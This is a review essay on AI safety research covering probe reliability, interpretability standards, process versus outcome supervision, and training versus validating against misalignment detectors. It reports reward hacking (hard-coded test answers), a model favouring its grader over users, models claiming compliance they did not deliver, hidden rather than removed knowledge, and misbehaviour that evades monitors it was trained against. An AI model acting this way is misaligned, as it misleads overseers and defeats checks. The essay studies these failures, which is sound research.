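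An investigator who can read each neuron in a model may still not understand what the neurons do together. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An investigator may therefore have more to piece together in the most capable models.

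Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that a model's neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they help an auditor find behaviours planted in a model. Its most useful result is that most of the methods tested for "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model could then fail every question about hacking and still contain the answers. A regulator would need evidence of this kind to know whether a company had removed a capability or only trained its model not to display it.

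### When a probe raises the alarm

Suppose a probe catches 99% of misaligned models and wrongly flags only 1% of sound ones. That sounds reliable enough to justify withdrawing any model it flags. But suppose also that only 1% of models are misaligned. Of 10,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 sound models. So

P(misaligned | flagged) = 99 / (99 + 99) = 50%

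and half of its alarms are false. How far to trust an alarm depends heavily on how common misalignment is.

| Share of models that are misaligned | Alarms that are right, one probe | Right when two independent probes both raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |

Behavioural tests have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer them to probes. An alarm that raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to 50% is still an excellent reason to investigate a model, though a poor reason to withdraw it straight away. A second probe helps as much as the table suggests only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, which is unlikely if researchers trained both on the same examples.

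When the probe doesn't flag a model, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 1% to about 0.01%. This is reassuring only if the probe detects 99% of misaligned models, and researchers can usually measure that rate only on models they have made misaligned themselves. If the probe detected just 60% of the models that became misaligned by accident, the probability for an unflagged model would be about 0.4%, forty times as high. The 1% is also a judgement, because nobody knows the true share of misaligned models, and two careful people could choose very different figures.

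### What is true and what persuades

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to withdraw a leading model. Withdrawal could cost a company billions of dollars, and the people deciding may know little about activations. Greenblatt imagines a method that reads a model's own predictions and indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. Human experts cannot see what is wrong with the action, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would then take drastic action, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. He thinks they would respond the same way to a deception probe that fired suspiciously often.

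He concludes that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Internal evidence could still help researchers find such behaviour, for example by leading them to an input on which the model does something outrageous. But he warns that researchers who search hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned, so they also have to show that they did not search too hard.

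Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that he partly agreed but didn't know who the argument was for. He doubted that anyone working on probes or autoencoders was counting on evidence that behaviour could never back up. Greenblatt answered that he often heard people propose that. He later cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who complained that researchers could not "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Greenblatt took this to imply that reading such thoughts would be enough to rally support.

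Shah instead saw interpretability as a source of understanding that researchers then use to produce behavioural evidence. He gave the example of researchers who studied an image recognition model's internals and predicted that it would mistake a picture of a whale for a shark if they added a baseball. They tried it, and anyone could see the result. Similarly, if a good deception probe fires, researchers can investigate until they can demonstrate deception or find that it was a false alarm. Shah worried that Greenblatt's post would discourage people from useful work on probes. Greenblatt said that he only wanted to make a point that people had often failed to think through, not to change anyone's priorities.

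Greenblatt had already listed finding new behavioural evidence among the uses of internal methods, so he and Shah differ mainly over how often this will work. Shah's approach is convincing where researchers can stage the bad behaviour and recognize it. It fails if the model would misbehave only in circumstances that nobody can stage, or if its actions are too subtle for people to see the harm. Internal evidence is most needed in these cases.

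Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought Greenblatt was probably right but had argued badly, and suggested looking at how people came to act on earlier dangers, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That case partly counts against Greenblatt. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, using instruments that few people could have checked, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals. But scientists had used such instruments for decades, and the public could easily understand the threat of skin cancer.

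Francesca Gomez made a similar point about medicine. Doctors sometimes treat patients who have no outward symptoms because of the electrical activity in their brains, having learned which patterns come before illness. She expected people to trust internal evidence about AI too, once it had matched known cases of bad behaviour. According to a reply in another copy of *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, evidently by Greenblatt, such matches would make internal evidence more convincing, but perhaps not by much unless they happened many times with models in real use.

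Scher pointed out, and Greenblatt agreed, that evidence may fail to persuade the public and still help people who want accurate beliefs, so none of this shows that internal evidence is weak. An engineer who thinks the probability of misalignment has risen to 50% can restrict what the model may do, even if the evidence wouldn't convince a minister. Conversely, evidence can be influential without revealing much about what a model is aiming at. Google's chatbot Gemini once told a user to die, and according to one commenter, European policy staff cite this single reply when they argue for holding AI companies accountable.

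A critic who objects to a hidden aim in itself cares whether the model has that aim. To her, behaviour is only evidence of the aim, just as a probe's reading is. Greenblatt's argument gives her no reason to change her view, but it suggests that she will need behavioural evidence to persuade anyone else to act on her view.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal evidence can establish a model's aims without extensive evidence about its behaviour. They are responding to Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to happen. Researchers usually list what a belief or an intention does, then look for something inside the model that does the same. Friedman and Duede argue that this method cannot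 rule out rival descriptions.

A probe trained on true and false sentences from a single setting could not distinguish belief from mere acceptance. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, but not when she would lose a lot by being wrong. We can find out which attitude a person has only by watching how she acts as the stakes and the evidence change.

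Friedman and Duede find the same ambiguity in research on intentions. When Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the last word while an alternative, "cat", continues to influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment to its choice that someone with an intention would have. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend something often keep a backup plan in mind and let it affect how they carry out their main plan, so the finding is also consistent with Claude having an intention.

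They therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour and vary the conversation, the tools available to the model and what it has already read. In one of their examples, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, their answers and choices shifted. Friedman and Duede also recommend "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. There is a precedent in neuroscience, where biologists studied how certain fish respond to electrical signals but learned which kind of signal came from prey only when they watched the fish hunt. They then knew what to look for in the brain, and found the mechanism that filters those signals.

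This is persuasive about belief and intention, but a safety auditor may only want to know whether something in the model predicts sabotage, whether or not it counts as a belief or intention. Behavioural research also needs a way to deal with models that act differently when they notice a test, a problem Friedman and Duede acknowledge but leave open. They think internal methods may produce important results without being the largest part of the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", because scientists need behavioural data to form plausible ideas about mechanisms.

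### Three standards for internal evidence

Lee and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that interpreting a model could itself count as evaluating it, alongside tests of its performance, if the claims that researchers make about its internals are

- *falsifiable*, so that some experiment could prove them wrong;
- *reproducible*, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs and on different inputs;
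- *predictive*, so that they say what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried.

They illustrate these standards with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine word. In the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron might represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", there may be nothing wrong with it. Both interpretations fit all the training data and differ only in what they predict for a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

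Lee and colleagues then score four kinds of method.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must reach its answer through concepts chosen by experts, such as the visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Claims about these models are easy to test, because doctors can correct a concept the model got wrong and see whether the diagnosis improves, but the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks. Attention maps show which parts of an input a model weights most heavily. They may help researchers form ideas, but they rarely yield claims that an experiment could refute.

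No method meets all three standards. The scores are broad judgements, and Lee and colleagues say little about how they reached each one. The "yes" for probes seems too favourable, given the truth probe that failed on negated sentences. The table also leaves out gradient methods, which did somewhat better than no internal tool in the *Pando* experiment. That experiment comes close to testing prediction directly, because the agent had to predict how a model would decide in cases it had not seen.

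Researchers can check a prediction about a model's behaviour only against what the model does, so the predictive standard brings Lee and colleagues close to Friedman and Duede. But an interpretation that has passed such checks can help researchers predict how the model will respond to inputs nobody has tried, which a record of past behaviour alone can't do. Researchers can't safely test a prediction about what a model would do if it controlled its developer's computers, but they can test the same interpretation in less dangerous situations, such as when the model could read a forbidden file or switch off a log. The more of those predictions come true, the more reason researchers have to believe the one they can't test.

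## Training AI on its method or on its results

Developers judge a language model many times before release, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring its attempts at tasks. They can reward a correct final answer, however the model reached it (*outcome supervision*), or reward each correct step (*process supervision*). Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes. It would earn full marks under outcome supervision, although the same method would wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4.

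Process supervision rewards the steps a model writes out, not its internal computation. The model might write those steps without having used them to find the answer. They are therefore behavioural evidence, like the answer itself, but they provide more to check.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two methods on school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They rewarded some models only for correct final answers. Others learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because it covers every step. Each model then produced 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a *reward model* (a second model trained to score solutions) chose among them. People also checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

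| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, then a reward for each step | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

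Models trained on final answers alone got the answer right about as often as models trained on worked solutions. But when a reward model chose the solution, training on final answers alone led to nearly three times as much faulty reasoning, with an error rate of 12.4%. The figures for reasoning are rough. That rate would be 2.1% counting only the mistakes that both checkers reported, and 22.8% counting every mistake that either reported.

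Uesato and colleagues also found that a model trained on results can learn something about method. They trained one reward model only on whether final answers were right, but its scores matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the correctness of the answers. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%, with hardly any human guidance on the steps. They caution that this may be specific to their set of problems.

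*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and much more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was right. It scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. For example, ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

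This reward model solved 78.2% of the test problems by choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large number. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions.

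Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore show that process supervision produces a reward model that is better at evaluating reasoning, but not whether it would improve the reasoning of the model that writes the solutions.

### What developers reward now

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so later researchers have tried to derive the labels from results. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step several times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This is a form of process supervision, but the scores depend on results, so a mistaken step scores well if the model usually recovers from it.

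Step-by-step grading also works less well on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes that existing step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard sets that Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues used.

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can have an AI judge score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for the method, the result or both. *RAR^2* (2026) found that more than 40% of the learning signal on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, came from criteria that the judge scored inconsistently. A setting that made the judge more consistent also lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

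Leading models now seem to learn mainly from results. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. Big training runs use about a million different environments. Lambert reproduces estimates that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Models still learn partly from method, because developers usually begin this stage by training them on complete examples of reasoning.

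### Pleasing the grader

Training an AI on its results rewards any behaviour that passes the check, whether or not it solves the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, to score well, current AI systems routinely hard-code answers to tests, train on the questions they will face, or play down problems in their work.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a general reason why designers' good intentions may not prevent this. In its model, an agent must sometimes choose between completing its task and serving another objective. Selection acts only on what an agent does, so selecting agents in a sandbox that rewards only the task favours those that always choose the task, whatever objectives their designers gave them.

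Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main reason OpenAI's o3 came to prioritise meeting its grader's criteria over doing what its users want. Meeting those criteria earns a reward under almost any scoring rule, but doing what users want earns one only when it also meets the criteria. The same argument applies to process supervision, since a grader scores the steps too. Process supervision only lets the grader catch more of the ways a model can score well without doing good work.

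In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a framework for measuring these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it "trait selection decomposition". It quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower how often a model shows a trait, such as cheating on tests. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

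A simplified calculation, separate from the framework, shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a model can develop narrow habits, each suited to one environment, or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each round of training multiplies a narrow habit's weight by 1.10 in its own environment and the general strategy's weight by 1.05 in every environment. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of a narrow habit's weight.

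| 200 rounds of training | Growth of a narrow habit | Growth of the general strategy | Which has more weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | about 190 million times | about 17,000 times | The narrow habit, by far |
| 20 in each of ten environments | 6.7 times | about 17,000 times | The general strategy, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 2 in each of a hundred environments | 1.2 times | about 17,000 times | The general strategy, by 14 to 1 |

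The forum post *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. A comment on the post points out that such results assume that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. Without that carryover, the general strategy in the table would have only 20 or 2 rounds to grow in each environment, and the narrow habits would dominate.

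Van der Weij and colleagues report checking their framework on several training pipelines and models. The o3 measurements are consistent with the prediction but cannot isolate the effect of variety, because later versions had also had more training. Variety should also favour other general strategies, including honestly doing what users ask, wherever graders reward that. The prediction is therefore most worrying if graders often reward something else.

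### Promising to follow a procedure

Sometimes people want a particular method for its own sake. An auditor may have to open every file individually, and a summary that happens to be right is no substitute for having opened them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, examined whether AI models follow such instructions, in 2,031 sessions. Shin defines the gap as

compliance gap = rate at which a model says it complies − rate at which it complies

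and measures actual compliance from logs of the model's actions. In the default condition, none of six models read 50 files one at a time in any of 60 sessions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

The models' compliance varied greatly with the task.

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
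| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards the text of a response and ignores how the model produced it. Recording reasons makes a response look more helpful, while reading files slowly earns no extra reward. This explanation fits the pattern, but Shin did not vary the rewards in training, and the tasks differ in other ways. Shin also offers a theorem that a reward based only on text makes the gap inevitable, but the argument shows only that models with different behaviour can earn the same reward, not that training will produce one that breaks its promises.

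The 0% figure should also be read with caution, because the default request was only to "check these files", and a model that checked them in a batch had arguably done so. When the request expressly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, Llama 3.3 in 10%, and GPT-4o in none. Models complied after a single correction in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones have had far more training on tasks where a program checks what they did.

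The result for masking personal data is harder to explain away, because that task had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. The study also shows that a model's own account is weak evidence of its method. Nine people judged sessions of both kinds from the models' text alone, and the majority failed to recognize any of the 15 in which a model had complied. Compliance was easy to determine from the logs. A developer who wanted compliance could therefore reward what the logs record, which would be harder to fake than a promise. However, a log shows that the model opened a file, but not whether it took any notice of the contents.

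### When a detector becomes a target

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so an obvious remedy is to train it against a detector of bad reasoning, which might read its written steps or its activations. But once the detector affects the reward, training optimises the model to satisfy the detector, which is only a proxy for good reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that training against an imperfect monitor can leave a model misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects.

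For someone who treats bad reasoning as a sign of harm, this is worse than having no detector, because it falsely reassures the developers. Someone who objects to the reasoning itself gains nothing, since the model still reasons that way.

Hu and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor during training without making it part of the reward. When the monitor flags an attempt, the resulting update can change only a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In their experiments, removing them also eliminated some cheating the monitor had missed. The accompanying paper, Cloud's *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), describes tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the monitors were simple, so the method may not work as well on leading models.

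### Checking finished models

Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. In a 2025 forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that this differs from training against the detector in kind, not just in degree.

In his example, 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model would produce an aligned one, meaning one without misaligned aims. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models trained with different ideas, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Another 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. So

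P(aligned | pass) = 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose instead that the developer trains every model to pass, and that passing is much easier to learn than alignment. All 1,000 models pass, but still only 100 are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

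MacDermott compares this to finding someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase until one succeeds, and that person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say the phrase. Anyone who reads the poster can look up the translation, so Bob learns almost nothing about who speaks French.

Checking is expensive, however, because only 18% of the models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one. A second, equally good test that made independent mistakes would raise the probability of alignment to 90%, but the developer would then need about 11 models, and few companies could afford to train and discard ten leading models.

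The method also depends on having some good ideas and a good test. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, then a pass raises the probability to just 2%. A commenter adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned one only about 35% of the time. If none of the ideas work, the developer will eventually get a misaligned model that passes.

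### Whether repeated rejection is training

The obvious objection to MacDermott is that repeated rejection is itself a slow form of training. Developers study what failed, keep what nearly passed and adjust it, so the test gradually shapes their models even though it is never part of the reward.

If developers learn enough from their failures to raise the pass rate among misaligned models from 10% to 30%, the probability that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. If the pass rate reaches 90%, that probability falls to 10%, the same as if the developers had trained on the test directly. These figures assume that developers learn only how to pass the test. If they also learn how to make aligned models, the probability could rise.

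MacDermott concedes that real checking lies between random search and training. But he points out that developers of other machine learning systems have long chosen between models by testing them on separate data, and that they seldom overfit to that data as badly as to their training data. One reason is probably that testing gives them less feedback than training does. According to Lambert, the developers of the model Beam used more than 100 million attempts in reinforcement learning. A developer who rejects five finished models gets only five verdicts, which leaves much less opportunity to fit the test's mistakes, especially if the testers report only whether a model passed.

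The difference between checking and training therefore remains, but the objection means that a detector becomes less reliable with repeated use. After many rejections, developers should trust a pass less than they would have the first time.

### Choosing what to reward

The case against training on any sign of good reasoning would also count against ordinary training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for alignment. Some are best used in training and others held in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that training against proxies can help produce the behaviour developers want, and cites the good behaviour of current language models as a hopeful sign. That evidence is somewhat circular, since developers judge good behaviour partly by the proxies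 they have trained on, but a model's usefulness to millions of people is still some evidence that it behaves well.

Rewarding the method helps most when the method is what people want, as with an audit, or when a grader can reliably recognize a good step, as in school mathematics. It also helps when wrong methods often produce right answers, because rewarding results would reinforce those methods.

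Rewarding a model's method does harm when the grader understands the task less well than the model. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first thought was a mistake, and it won the game. Trainers who rewarded only moves that experts approved of would have taught it not to play that move. Rewarding the method can also do harm when the grader sees only the model's description of what it did, because the model may learn to write better descriptions without improving its method.

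A detector of deception or hidden aims calls for more caution than a grader of arithmetic, because developers have few other ways to discover that it has failed. Someone will eventually notice the wrong sums that a faulty grader accepts, but a model whose deception goes undetected seems honest. Developers who train against one such detector therefore need others that were not used in training and that make different mistakes.

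It is hard to know in advance whether different detectors make different mistakes, but researchers could test this. They could plant faults in models, train the models against one detector, and measure how often the detectors held in reserve still find the faults that survive. If the reserve detectors miss these faults too, they give much less protection than their number suggests.
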